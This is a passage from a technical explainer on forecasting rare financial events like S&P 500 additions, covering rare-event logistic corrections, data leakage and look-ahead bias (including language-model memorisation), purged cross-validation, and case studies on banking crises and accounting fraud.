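ln{[(1 − τ) ÷ τ] × [y ÷ (1 − y)]}

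from the intercept, the constant that logistic regression adds to every company's score. Here τ is the true base rate and y is the share of events in the sample.

Suppose the full data have 200 joiners in 20,000 rows, and the researcher collects all 200 joiners and a random 1,000 of the others. Then the base rate τ is 1%, the joiners' share of the sample y is one sixth, and the correction is ln(99 × 0.2), or 2.99. A prediction of 50% becomes 4.8%. The ranking of companies stays the same, so the AUROC does too. The method requires that the researcher choose the non-joiners at random and that the base rate still hold in the forecast period.

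The same shift corrects most of the error that rebalancing introduces. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues re-estimated the intercept on the original data, the average overestimate almost disappeared. Models trained with SMOTE still tended to give probabilities that were too extreme, because changing the intercept moves every company's log-odds by the same amount and cannot bring them closer together.

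King and Zeng also dealt with a separate problem that arises even when the sample has the true base rate. When events are few, logistic regression underestimates the log-odds on average. For a model with only an intercept, the average error is roughly (τ − 0.5) ÷ [nτ(1 − τ)], where τ is the base rate and n is the number of rows. With 500 rows and a base rate of 1%, the error is about −0.10, which makes the odds about 10% too low. With 50,000 rows, it is negligible.

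David Firth's 1993 penalty reduces this error during model fitting. In a model with only an intercept, it is equivalent to adding half an event and half a non-event to the data, so five joiners in 500 become 5.5 in 501.

Firth's penalty is most useful when a predictor separates the events perfectly. Suppose all five joiners, but only 100 of the other 495 companies, have recently raised their dividends. Ordinary logistic regression gives that predictor an infinite weight and forecasts a probability of exactly zero for companies without a dividend rise. The penalty adds half a company to each of the four groups (joiners and non-joiners, with and without a dividend rise), and the estimated odds of joining are then about 43 times as high with a dividend rise as without one. This estimate is finite but still very uncertain, because there are only five joiners.

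Firth's penalty slightly distorts the probabilities. In the intercept-only example, it raises the average forecast from 1.0% to 1.1%, although exactly 1% of the companies joined. Re-estimating the intercept after the fit removes the excess.

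## How does information from the future get into a forecast?

Gencay's planted strategy, which traded on the next day's return, was an extreme case of data leakage. Most leaks come from ordinary steps, such as matching two tables by date or choosing which companies to study, so a researcher can easily miss them.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, sorted leaks into eight types. They define leakage as any link between predictors and outcome that comes from how the researcher collected, sampled or processed the data and that does not exist in the cases the research is about, so the term covers more than information from the future.

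| Type of leak | Example in an index-change forecast |
|---|---|
| No test set | Scoring a random forest on the same additions it learned from |
| Processing training and test rows together | Creating artificial joiners with SMOTE before splitting the data |
| Choosing predictors on all rows | Finding the columns that best separate joiners from other companies in all 42 quarters, then testing on the last two |
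| Duplicate rows | Listing a company once for each of its two share classes, with one copy in training and one in the test |
| Illegitimate predictors | Using the share of a company that S&P 500 funds own at the end of the quarter in which it joins |
| Temporal leakage | Training on 2015 to 2023 and testing on 2014 |
| Dependence between training and test rows | Training on Uber's second-quarter row and testing on its nearly identical third-quarter row |
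| Sampling bias in the test set | Leaving out companies close to the size threshold, which are the hardest to call |

Kapoor and Narayanan give no general rule for spotting an illegitimate predictor, because legitimacy depends on the task. For example, a forecast of third-quarter index changes can legitimately use index-fund ownership on 30 June, but not on 30 September, when ownership already reflects those changes.

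They also collected 20 reviews, from 17 fields, in which researchers had found errors in published machine-learning studies. All 20 reviews reported leakage, and together they covered 329 affected papers. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), put the total at 294. By May 2024, the pair's running list on Princeton University's site, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields, including 156 from one review of legal research. The list also has 16 affected papers from a radiology review, compared with 62 in the 2022 version, so the totals depend partly on how strictly each review is read.

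These totals don't give the share of all studies that leak, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that reported errors. Their list has no entry for finance, probably because nobody had done a suitable review. In computer security, *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found leakage in 57% of the language-model papers it examined. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) covered 164 conference papers and found that only 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias, which is the use of information from after the decision time. Only two (1.2%) mentioned survivorship bias, which arises when a data set leaves out companies that later failed, merged or delisted. A study can avoid a bias without mentioning it, so these figures show only how little attention these biases get.

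### Announcement dates and filing dates

A change to the S&P 500 becomes public before it takes effect. Suppose a researcher dates Cheniere Energy's addition to 21 December 2026, the day it takes effect. The researcher would then count a model's forecast on 18 December as a correct prediction, even though the change had been public for two weeks. The model's inputs may also include a price rise that the announcement caused.

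The gap between the announcement of an index change and its effective date matters more when the model makes forecasts more often. With five days' notice and changes spread evenly over the year, only about one change in 18 would be announced in one quarter and take effect in the next. In a data set with one row per company per day, every change would have several rows between its announcement and its effective date.

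Company accounts involve longer delays. If a company first passes the S&P 500's profit test with third-quarter results published on 5 November, a row dated 30 September that contains those results shows the company as eligible five weeks before the index committee could have known. Agrawal and colleagues created columns with the previous quarter's figures to avoid this. In *AlphaZeroBeta*, a study of a trading system on seven stock indices, Belyakov (2026) assumed that all accounts became public 60 days after the period ended. A fixed delay is easier to apply than thousands of separate filing dates, but it still leaks the accounts of any company that takes more than 60 days to file.

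Companies also correct their accounts, sometimes years later, and a database that keeps only the latest version will contain figures that nobody had at the time. Suppose a company reports a profit, joins the index, and later restates the profit as a loss. The committee saw a profitable company, but the model's data contain an unprofitable one that joined without meeting the index's rules. This error could lower the score of an index forecast, but it would more likely raise the score of an accounting fraud forecast, because the correction may be the first public sign of the fraud.

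Agrawal and colleagues used the number of restatements as a predictor. This leaks future information into the forecast if they counted each restatement from the period it corrects rather than the day the company disclosed it. They do not report which date they used.

### Companies chosen with hindsight

Information from the future can also enter through the list of companies. Suppose a researcher lists every company that was in the S&P 500 at any time in a ten-year period. If five companies join each quarter and none joins twice, 200 companies on the list are outside the index at the start and join it later in the period.

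| Quarter | Companies that have not yet joined | Joining this quarter | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 21 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 39 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 100% |

Researchers usually test on the last quarters, where the distortion is greatest. In quarter 40, a rule that flags every company that has not yet joined would have perfect precision and recall without using any facts about the companies' businesses. Agrawal and colleagues avoided this error by reselecting the 800 largest companies each quarter, including many that never joined.

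A sample built from today's index members is worse for predicting deletions, because it leaves out every company that left the index for good. Any company in the sample that was outside the index in an earlier year joined it later, as in the ten-year list.

Requiring complete data is a milder version of the same mistake. *LENS* (2026), a study of share-price forecasts, took the S&P 500's members on 30 September 2023 and kept the 450 with trading data for the whole study period. The tests began in October 2023, so the sample could not include a company that stopped trading during them. This requirement removes some unusual outcomes from a price forecast, but it would remove many of the deletions from an index forecast, because most deletions are connected with mergers and similar events.

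The remedy for survivorship bias is a list of the companies in the index on each date. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) used such lists for the S&P 500 from 2020 to 2025. Belyakov used them for six of his seven indices. For the Shanghai index he had only the list of 1 February 2025, and he calls this the study's main survivorship problem.

### Trading volume in the Columbia forecast

Agrawal and colleagues' random forest relied most on three-month trading volume. The team recorded index membership on the last day of each quarter. If the three months of volume ended on that same day, the figure for a company that joined in September would include the shares that index funds bought because it had joined.

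Those purchases, almost 7% of a typical added company's shares in 2020, are large enough to noticeably raise the average volume. A company that barely meets the S&P 500's liquidity rule trades 75% of its public shares in a year, or about 19% in a quarter, so the purchases alone could raise its three-month volume by more than a third. For a company that trades twice its public shares in a year, the increase would be about 14%.

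Agrawal and colleagues describe lagging "financial metrics from the previous quarter" but do not report whether trading volume was one of them, so the leak is possible but unproven. Any leak probably had little effect on the F1 of 0.85, because only about five members are new each quarter. It also doesn't explain the forest's early predictions for Uber and Jabil, because index funds had no reason to buy their shares yet.

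The leak could matter much more for the few additions that the forest classified correctly. The team could test this by ending the three-month window before each announcement, retraining the model and counting the correctly classified additions again. The one-month return, another predictor, needs the same check because the announcement can move the share price.

### How much is each leak worth?

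*When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of individual errors. It starts with a correctly timed test of a stock-picking strategy, then breaks one rule at a time while keeping the data, model, trading costs and test years the same. In the correct version, a model ranks companies after the market closes, using data up to that moment, and the strategy buys the top tenth at the next day's opening price.

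They tested five errors:

- **Centred averages:** the moving averages for a given day include the three days after it.
- **Same-day-open trading:** the model uses the day's closing price and volume, but the strategy buys at that morning's opening price.
- **Same-day-close trading:** the strategy buys at the closing price that the model has just used.
- **Full-sample normalising:** the researcher rescales each predictor using its mean and standard deviation over all years, including the test years.
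- **Future correlations:** the researcher works out which shares move together using returns from before and after the decision.

The table shows how each error changed the Sharpe ratio for large American companies when the models forecast returns over five trading days. The momentum rule ranks companies by their return over the past 20 days. Ridge is a linear regression that keeps its weights small, LightGBM combines decision trees, and the last two models are neural networks.

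| Model | Correct Sharpe ratio | Centred averages | Same-day open | Same-day close | Full-sample normalising | Future correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum rule | 0.49 | 0.00 | +5.41 | +0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ridge | 0.68 | +19.43 | +21.65 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| LightGBM | 0.57 | +20.11 | +22.83 | −0.03 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| LSTM | 0.25 | +4.67 | +4.26 | +0.21 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
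| Transformer | −0.20 | +9.19 | +6.09 | +0.41 | +0.38 | +0.26 |

Two of the errors produced Sharpe ratios far above those of any real strategy, and the Chinese results had the same pattern. Centred moving averages included data from the first three days after the decision, which are a large part of a five-day return. The momentum rule doesn't use moving averages, so that error didn't affect it. Full-sample normalising added almost nothing for most models, because an average over many years contains very little information about one company's next five days.

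However, even a small gain can change a conclusion. Normalising on the full sample raised the transformer's Sharpe ratio from −0.20 to 0.18, although some of the increase may be chance variation in training.

The study also has survivorship bias. Its American data cover 439 companies from 2010 to 2024, with at least 422 present on every trading day, so most companies that disappeared during that period must be missing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not maintain a point-in-time list of companies. The missing companies could make the correct Sharpe ratios too high, but they affect the gains less because both versions of each test use the same companies.

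Tests outside finance also found that some leaks affect model scores much more than others. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran controlled comparisons on 2,047 data sets. Fitting scalers and similar steps on all the data changed the AUROC by at most about 0.005, while choosing a model by its test score raised it by 0.040. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, found almost no effect from rescaling on eight data sets, but choosing predictors using all rows added 0.019.

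The largest leak Sharma measured came from replacing a category with the average outcome of its members. For example, an index forecaster might replace each industry code with the share of its companies that joined the index. If an industry has only two companies, each company's own outcome makes up half of that share. The leak raised the AUROC by 0.059 with about two rows per category, but by only 0.006 with about 50. Events made up at least 32% of the rows in all of Sharma's data sets, so these increases may differ when events are rare.

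The same leak can also matter more in one forecast than in another. Three extra days of data help a great deal in predicting a five-day return, but very little in predicting which companies will join an index next quarter, unless the announcement falls within those three days.

### What a language model remembers

A language model can bring information from the future into a forecast even if every date in the researcher's data is correct. Its training text runs up to a cutoff date and includes articles written after the events the researcher wants to forecast. If someone in 2026 asks a recent model which companies would join the S&P 500 in December 2023, the model may reproduce the answer from news reports in its training text.

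Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, looked for this leakage in four ways. They first ran five trading agents built on GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023, over a half-year period before that cutoff, in 2021, and another after it, in 2024. The market rose by about 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later one. The periods may have differed in other ways, and *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) notes that comparing results before and after the cutoff cannot by itself separate leakage from skill.

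The other three tests checked for memory more directly. Li and colleagues changed the news, prices and indicators that the agents received, and 69 to 82% of the predictions stayed the same, although an agent might also ignore a changed input for reasons unrelated to memory. They also asked GPT-4o and two other models 2,000 questions about market events from 2022 and early 2023, and average accuracy on each type of question was between 85 and 93%. Finally, they trained two smaller models further on market data that included the test period. Accuracy in that period rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other, while accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth.

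Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, devised a test for individual forecasts. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price went "up" or "down" that day, with "unknown" as a third option. Their recall score, the combined probability of "up" and "down", measures how strongly the model seems to have memorized the outcome. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when its shares soared after news of a government loan, the probability of "up" was about 99.99%. For dates after the model's cutoff in December 2023, the average recall score fell to almost zero.

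Gao and colleagues then checked whether the model's forecasts from news headlines were better where its recall was stronger. On average, when the model rated a headline one step more favourably, the next-day return was 0.21 percentage points higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the recall score raised that difference by 0.067 points, or about a third. In 2024, after the cutoff, recall made no significant difference. An index forecaster could adapt the test by asking the model whether a named company joined the S&P 500 in a given month, without giving it any other facts.

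A date alone can lead a model to use what it learned in training about that period, even when the data don't name a company. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models monthly economic data from 2005 onwards, with and without the date. In all six models released in 2026, showing the date made predictions for crisis months, such as late 2008, more pessimistic relative to those for calm months. When the data carried a false date, the pessimism matched the false date. The three models from 2024 with usable results showed no such effect, so researchers can't assume that newer models are safer.

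The size of the problem varies by task. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, cites a study that found only a modest bias in forecasts of next-day returns from news. In another study, hiding company names improved returns even in the period covered by the model's training data, apparently because the model's general knowledge of the companies interfered more than it helped.

Hiding names is only a partial remedy. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* replaced the names of companies, products and executives with codes, but does not claim to have blocked every leak. The survey also reports that telling a model to ignore later events did not help in one study, while training a model only on earlier text did.

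The most direct solution is to test on events after the cutoff. Jia found that models' usable knowledge ended as much as eight months before the date their makers reported, and that the end dates differed by 22 months between companies, so each model needs its own test period. A one-year test period contains only about 20 additions to the S&P 500. If a model predicts ten of them, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 30% to 70%.

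### Keeping later information out

For ordinary data, the basic protection is a point-in-time database, which keeps every version of a figure and the date it became public. Jia used archived versions of official statistics. Belyakov had no such archive for economic data, so he delayed each figure by one publication period.

The researcher also needs to know the date each field became available. Zhang and colleagues recorded this date for each predictor, along with its source columns and the period it covers. The invented example below is for a forecast made at the end of 30 September.

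| Field | Period or date it describes | Available from | Use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing price | 30 September | 30 September | Yes |
| Quarterly accounts | April to June | 4 August | Yes |
| Quarterly accounts | July to September | 5 November | No |
| Corrected accounts | April to June | 10 March next year | No |
| Index change | Takes effect 4 October | 29 September | Yes, but do not count it as a successful forecast |

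A program can then reject any row with a field whose availability date is after the decision time. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a test of AI agents that find their own financial data, uses programs to check the data and simulated trades, and fails any run that uses data that wasn't yet available at the decision time. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a 21-question form on which researchers must explain, among other things, why each predictor is legitimate. They tried it on studies of civil war and acknowledge that readers can't verify the answers without the code and data.

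A researcher can also test the whole procedure by altering the future:

1. Choose a past decision date and record the forecast for every company.
2. Replace everything that became available after that date with random values, including later prices, accounts and membership lists.
3. Run the whole procedure again with the same random settings, from choosing the companies to training the model.
4. Compare the forecasts. If any of them has moved, later information is getting in.

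Zhang and colleagues applied a version of this test to their ridge model. When they altered later data, the correct version's scores stayed the same, but the scores of the version with centred averages changed. For trading at the same day's open, they replaced the closing price, volume and other later figures with values known at the open. In the 2024 test, the Sharpe ratio of the version with centred averages then fell by 35 on the American data and by 20 on the Chinese data, while the correct version's ratio changed only slightly.

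The test depends on correct availability dates. If a database stores a corrected profit under the original filing date, the researcher will leave that figure unchanged, so the forecast won't change and the test will miss the error. The test will also miss hindsight in the choice of companies unless the researcher rebuilds the list in step 3. It can't detect later information that a language model learned in training either, because changing the data files doesn't change the model.

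## How should the data be divided between training and testing?

Even when every date in the data is correct, a test can overstate a model's performance if closely related rows, such as two consecutive quarters for Uber, are divided between the training and test sets. Rows from the same quarter are also related, because they share the same stock market and index committee. A researcher has to decide which related rows to keep in the same set, based on what the score is supposed to measure.

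### Five ways to split the rows

| Split | What the score estimates | What training and test rows still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds | Performance on rows missing from a data set the model has mostly seen | Companies, dates and knowledge of later events |
| Folds by company | Performance on unfamiliar companies in familiar quarters | Dates and knowledge of later events |
| Folds by review date | Performance at an unfamiliar review, given the reviews before and after it | Companies, knowledge of later events and overlapping label periods |
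| Expanding window | Performance if someone had used the model at the time | Companies, and label periods that overlap where training ends |
| Purged folds with an embargo | Performance in an unfamiliar period, given more distant periods on both sides | Companies and knowledge of later events |

If the data are split at random into ten folds, each test row from a company with 42 quarterly rows has about 37 of that company's other rows in the training set. A flexible model can learn to recognise the company, which is nearly enough to predict index membership because membership rarely changes.

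Splitting the data by company keeps all of a company's rows in the same fold, so the model is never tested on a company it was trained on. This suits a forecaster who wants to know how well the model will work on newly listed companies. But if the whole market rose in one quarter, the model can learn that from the training companies and apply it to the test companies.

An expanding-window test trains on all the data before each test period, as Agrawal and colleagues did in their cross-validation. Companies still appear in both the training and test data, but this is usually legitimate, since a forecaster in 2023 also knew Uber's history up to then. But the earliest models train on very few events. The textbook chapter *Backtesting with Historical Market Data* also points out that this test follows only one historical path, while ordinary cross-validation tests several scenarios, most of which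 never happened in that order.

### Overlapping labels

Folds by date can leak when the label looks far ahead. Suppose the label is 1 if a company joins the index in the 12 months after the row's date, and the four test rows run from 31 December 2020 to 30 September 2021. The timeline for one company is then:

| Row dates | Months covered by the labels | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 31 December 2019 | Up to December 2020 | Train |
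| 31 March to 30 September 2020 (3 rows) | April 2020 to September 2021 | Purge |
| 31 December 2020 to 30 September 2021 (4 rows) | January 2021 to September 2022 | Test |
| 31 December 2021 to 30 June 2022 (3 rows) | January 2022 to June 2023 | Purge |
| 30 September 2022 to 30 June 2023 (4 rows) | October 2022 to June 2024 | Embargo |
| From 30 September 2023 | From October 2023 | Train |

If the company joins the index in February 2021, the label is 1 in the test row for December 2020 and in the three rows before it. Training on those three rows gives the model information about an event that nobody knew of on 31 December 2020, so its test score overstates how well it can predict such events. Purging removes every training row whose label period overlaps with that of a test row.

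An embargo removes further training rows after the test period, because predictors use past data. The row for 30 September 2022 might include profits for the previous 12 months, which fall within the period covered by the test labels. The embargo in the table lasts four quarters because the longest predictor covers a year. The newsletter Return on Effort suggests an embargo of 1% of the periods in the test set, but for quarterly data that is almost always less than one quarter.

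An expanding-window test has no training rows after the test period, so it needs purging only before that period. In *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018) predicted whether a crisis would start 5 to 12 quarters later. For a forecast made in the first quarter of 2006, they could generally use training rows only up to the first quarter of 2003, because the labels for later quarters were still unknown.

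A label that covers only the next quarter needs no purging in quarterly data, since each label period ends before the next one begins. Longer labels can require discarding a lot of data. In the timeline above, testing on four quarters means discarding ten others.

### Combinatorial purged cross-validation

Marcos López de Prado proposed a more elaborate version in 2018. Combinatorial purged cross-validation divides the history into N consecutive groups and tests every possible set of k groups, after purging and embargoing the rest. The number of splits is

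N! ÷ [k! × (N − k)!].

Testing ten groups two at a time gives 45 splits. Each group is in the test set in nine of them, so every quarter gets nine forecasts, which the researcher can assemble into nine complete histories. An investor can then see how much the result varies instead of relying on a single history. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) tested eight of ten groups at a time, which also gives 45 splits but 36 histories. However, this leaves at most two groups for training each model.

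*Backtest Overfitting in the Machine Learning Era* (Arian and colleagues, 2024) used simulated markets to compare combinatorial cross-validation with ordinary cross-validation, purged cross-validation and expanding-window-style tests, which move forward in time. The combinatorial method had the lowest probability of backtest overfitting and the best deflated Sharpe ratio results, while the forward tests did worst. Ordinary and purged cross-validation performed about equally well.

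The comparison favours the combinatorial method for selecting trading strategies, but it used a simulated market, which follows a process the researcher fixed in advance. Later data from such a market can be a good guide to earlier data. A model of a real index that is trained on data from 2024 and tested on data from 2015 may use relationships that didn't exist in 2015.

The many histories also share the same events, so 36 histories built from 200 index additions still contain only those 200 additions. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) had already raised this objection to the related method of Bailey and colleagues, whose test sets overlap heavily and therefore give correlated results. When a researcher tests on eight of ten groups, any two test sets share at least six.

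Purging makes the shortage worse. Suppose a researcher divides 40 quarters of data into ten groups, tests on two groups at a time and uses the 12-month label from the timeline. That leaves 32 quarters for training, of which purging and the embargo can remove 20.

### Unfamiliar companies and unfamiliar rebalancings

*Stock Predictability around S&P 500 Rebalancing Events*, a 2025 student project by Li and He at Columbia University, shows how much the choice of split can matter. It forecasts whether each company's share price will rise in the next hour on a rebalancing day. Forecasting index membership is a different task, but the data have the same structure, with about 500 companies observed on each of a few dates.

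The data covered three rebalancings, in September 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Training on 80% of the companies and testing on the other 20% gave an accuracy of 53.8%. Training on September and testing on December gave 33%. Training on September and December and testing on March gave 49%.

Shares tend to move together, so a model trained on some companies and tested on others from the same period has an advantage. At 14:00 on the December date, only 5.8% of the shares went on to rise. A rule that learned each hour's more common direction from some companies would have been right about 68% of the time on the others that day, without any information about them.

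The 33% accuracy makes the model look worse than it was. At 14:00 the model was right only 7% of the time, because it predicted rises when almost everything fell. In the other two hours of the December test, accuracy averaged 46%. The AUROC for December was 0.615, above the 0.5 expected by chance, but within the separate hours it was 0.54, 0.51 and 0.44. The model may have learned more about differences between hours than between companies. In March the AUROC was 0.49.

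Li and He use the split by company as a quick check and base their main results on tests that hold out whole rebalancings. With only two held-out dates, they can't say how well the model would do at a typical rebalancing, but the 53.8% is clearly not a reliable estimate of that.

### Banking crises

Beutel and colleagues used more events and a stricter test. Their data covered 22 banking crises in 15 advanced economies between 1970 and 2016, and they compared logistic regression with four machine-learning methods. They measured performance by relative usefulness, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate when missed crises and false alarms are weighted equally. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always or never warns of a crisis scores 0.

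The table shows the scores with all ten predictors. For the out-of-sample scores, Beutel and colleagues retrained each model every quarter from 2005 to 2016 on the data available at the time. The k-nearest-neighbours method bases each forecast on the outcomes of the most similar rows in the training data.

| Method | Same data for training and testing | Out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.61 |
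| Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Support vector machine | 0.93 | −0.19 |

The random forest fitted past crises almost perfectly but was no use for predicting new ones. Logistic regression correctly flagged 45 of the 60 country-quarters that preceded a crisis and raised 35 false alarms in the other 241. It also scored highest on two of the three smaller sets of predictors. On the third, which described the general economy, every method scored below zero. The 2019 journal version, *Does Machine Learning Help us Predict Banking Crises?*, reached the same conclusion.

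Earlier researchers had favoured random forests partly because they judged them by cross-validation. One study that Beutel and colleagues discuss reported an AUROC of 0.94 for a random forest and 0.84 and 0.93 for two logistic regressions. The label for one crisis covers eight consecutive quarters, so random folds will almost always put some of those quarters in the training set and others in the test set. A model can then score well by recognising a crisis from its training data.

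Even the direction of the split can change the result. Beutel and colleagues' logistic regression had a usefulness of 0.69 when trained on data up to mid-2005 and tested on the later years, but only 0.27 when trained on the later years and tested on the earlier ones. The second model had far fewer rows to train on, and about 20% of them preceded a crisis, compared with 7.5% of the earlier rows.

Other researchers have also found that machine learning does better in forward tests. Beutel and colleagues point to a 2017 study by Holopainen and Sarlin, in which more than 95% of the pre-crisis rows fell in the test period, so the first models had very few crises to learn from. Beutel and colleagues think this explains much of the disagreement.

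Researchers at the Bank of England and the European Central Bank found that most of their machine-learning models predicted financial crises better than logistic regression, both in cross-validation and when trained only on past data (Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues, 2019, *Credit Growth, the Yield Curve and Financial Crisis Prediction*). They used annual data on 17 countries from 1870 to 2016. After exclusions, they had 1,249 rows, of which 95 came one or two years before a crisis. They reported the same result in the paper's 2021 version.

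Bluwstein and colleagues attribute part of the difference to their longer history, which contains more crises. They also used different predictors, including the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. So a forward test doesn't always favour the simpler model. The test period in Beutel and colleagues' study mostly covers the crisis of 2007 and 2008, which struck many countries at once, so a model that happened to suit that crisis would look more accurate than it is. *Answering the Queen* avoids choosing a single model by combining the forecasts of many and changing their weights over time.

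### Frauds that last for years

A split by date can also fail when one event continues from the training years into the test years. In *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms Using a Machine Learning Approach*, Bao, Ke and colleagues (2020) looked for companies whose accounts the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later found to be fraudulent. Their data had 146,045 rows, each describing one company in one year. The 964 fraudulent rows belonged to 413 cases.

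For each year from 2003 to 2008, researchers trained boosted decision trees on data that ended two years earlier and flagged the 1% of companies with the highest scores. They reported 16 correct flags, compared with nine for a logistic regression from earlier research.

Many frauds last for several years, so a model could do well by recognising a company whose earlier fraud it had seen in training. Bao and colleagues wrote that they had prevented this by relabelling a fraud's training years as honest if the fraud continued into the test year.

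Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, found that the program had left the training labels in place for 17 of the frauds. Missing data had left a gap in the company's history in each case, so the fraud had two identifiers and the program treated the years before and after the gap as separate frauds. Ten of the 16 correct flags came from these 17 cases. When Walker restored the original identifiers, correct flags fell to nine and precision fell from 4.5% to 2.5%, slightly below the logistic regression's 2.63%. A small part of the drop had another cause, since Walker got only 15 correct flags from the original program and data.

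In *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"*, Bao, Ke and colleagues (2021) replied that the problem did not change their conclusions and that Walker should have retuned the number of trees after changing the labels. In *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, Walker (2021) pointed out that Bao, Ke and colleagues' own retuned model made only ten correct flags.

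In a 2022 erratum, Bao and colleagues acknowledged that about 10% of the frauds spanning the training and test periods had kept their training labels, and that this had helped the model. *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?* (Gow, 2022) gives the corrected figures.

| Measure, 2003 to 2008 | Boosted trees, as published | Boosted trees, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
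| Correct flags | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| AUROC | 0.725 | 0.723 | about 0.67 |
| Top-of-list score | 0.049 | 0.024 | 0.027 |

The top-of-list score (NDCG@k) gives more credit for frauds ranked higher within the flagged 1%. Correcting the labels halved this score but barely changed the AUROC, which depends on the ranking of all the companies. The boosted trees still have the better AUROC, while the logistic regression is slightly ahead on NDCG@k, which Bao and colleagues had called more useful to regulators. One model made ten correct flags and the other eight, a difference too small to show which is better.

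The erratum called the problem a coding error. Walker disagreed in *Erroneous Erratum to Accounting Fraud Article*, arguing that the program was sound and the problem was in the data set's identifiers. In that case, checking only the program would not have revealed it.

The agreed remedy has a weakness, because it uses the test labels to decide which training labels to change. A forecaster at the time would simply have counted a fraud only once it was public. The car-parts maker Delphi committed fraud from 2000 to 2004, and the SEC issued its findings in 2006. A model forecasting fraud in 2003 should therefore not have had Delphi's earlier years labelled as fraud, whether or not Delphi was in the test data. The two-year gap between the training and test data was too short to ensure this.

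Index changes become public within days, so this problem is much smaller for index forecasters. It returns if they use labels that depend on events a year or more ahead.

### When the index provider changes the rules

Any split of historical data tests a model under past index rules. In 2026, several index providers changed their rules because some very large private companies, including SpaceX, were preparing to go public.

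Nasdaq changed how soon a newly listed company can join the Nasdaq-100, an index of about 100 large companies listed on its exchange. The wait was previously at least three months, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX, Big IPOs Are Set to Gain Fast Entry to Nasdaq 100* (2026). Under Nasdaq's *Index Methodology* (2026), a company qualifies for fast entry if its market capitalisation at the end of its seventh trading day would rank among the 40 largest in the index. Nasdaq announces the addition after the tenth trading day and normally makes it after the 15th, according to its *Index Methodology Change Log* (2026).

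FTSE Russell followed in May with a new rule that lets large new listings qualify after their fifth trading day instead of waiting for a quarterly review, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Gets a Route for Faster FTSE Russell Index Inclusion* (2026). S&P Dow Jones Indices kept the S&P 500's 12-month wait and profit test, although it relaxed the float rule for its much broader total-market indices.

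A random forest trained on Nasdaq-100 changes up to April 2026, with time since listing as a predictor, would have no examples of a company joining within three months of listing. On a very large company's ninth trading day, it would put the company's chance of joining the following week close to zero. Under the new rule, the company is almost certain to join. A fast entry also doesn't require another company to leave, so a model that had learned to pair each addition with a deletion would predict a departure that might not happen.

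No split of the older data would have revealed either error. A forecaster who followed Nasdaq's announcements could have corrected both in advance. Nasdaq consulted the market in February, announced its decision on 30 March and put the new rules into effect on 1 May (Nasdaq, 2026). A forecaster who replicates the index rules only has to change the waiting period and add the new size test.

A model can still learn patterns from older events that the new rules don't affect, such as which members are likely takeover targets. Researchers can also make older events more useful by measuring companies against the rules in force at the time. When the S&P 500's size threshold rose from $20.5 billion to $22.7 billion in July 2025, a company worth $21.5 billion lost its eligibility. Its raw market capitalisation would give a model no sign of this change, but its capitalisation divided by the threshold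 would fall from 1.05 to 0.95.

Even when index rules stay the same, past additions may be a poor guide to future ones. Shortly before SpaceX's planned listing, Lipschultz and Hajric (2026) reported in *SpaceX and other mega IPOs may wait years* that analysts at Evercore ISI did not expect the company to make an annual profit until 2027, which could delay its entry to the S&P 500 until 2028. The closest precedent is Tesla. It traded for more than ten years before meeting the profit requirement in 2020 (Morningstar, *The SpaceX IPO*). A model can learn from hundreds of past additions that unprofitable companies stay out, but it has little evidence on how quickly the index committee will act once a company worth more than a trillion dollars qualifies.

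### A longer history or a more relevant one?

Including older data adds more events, but those events may come from a different selection process. Suppose a forecaster is estimating the share of S&P 500 additions that come from the MidCap 400, and the true share today is 70%. With 20 additions a year, three years of data give 60 additions and a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Fifteen years give 300 additions and a standard error of less than 3 points.

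If the average share over the 15 years was 67%, the longer history is better. Its typical error, combining the 3-point bias with chance variation, is about 4 points. If the average was 60%, the longer history's typical error is about 10 points, and the three recent years are better despite having only a fifth as many events.

Beutel and colleagues tested this trade-off by dropping everything before 1980, about a sixth of their data. Governments controlled the financial system more tightly in the 1970s, which was a good reason to drop those years. But the logistic regression's forecasts got worse without them, so the extra observations helped more than a closer match to current conditions. Bluwstein and colleagues used data going back to 1870 but left out the two world wars and most of the 1930s.

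A researcher can compare several starting dates for the training data by running an expanding-window test within it. The starting date is then a tuned setting like any other, so the score of each date needs the same safeguards against overfitting, such as nested cross-validation. The comparison works best when change is gradual, because the data then already include some of the recent events.

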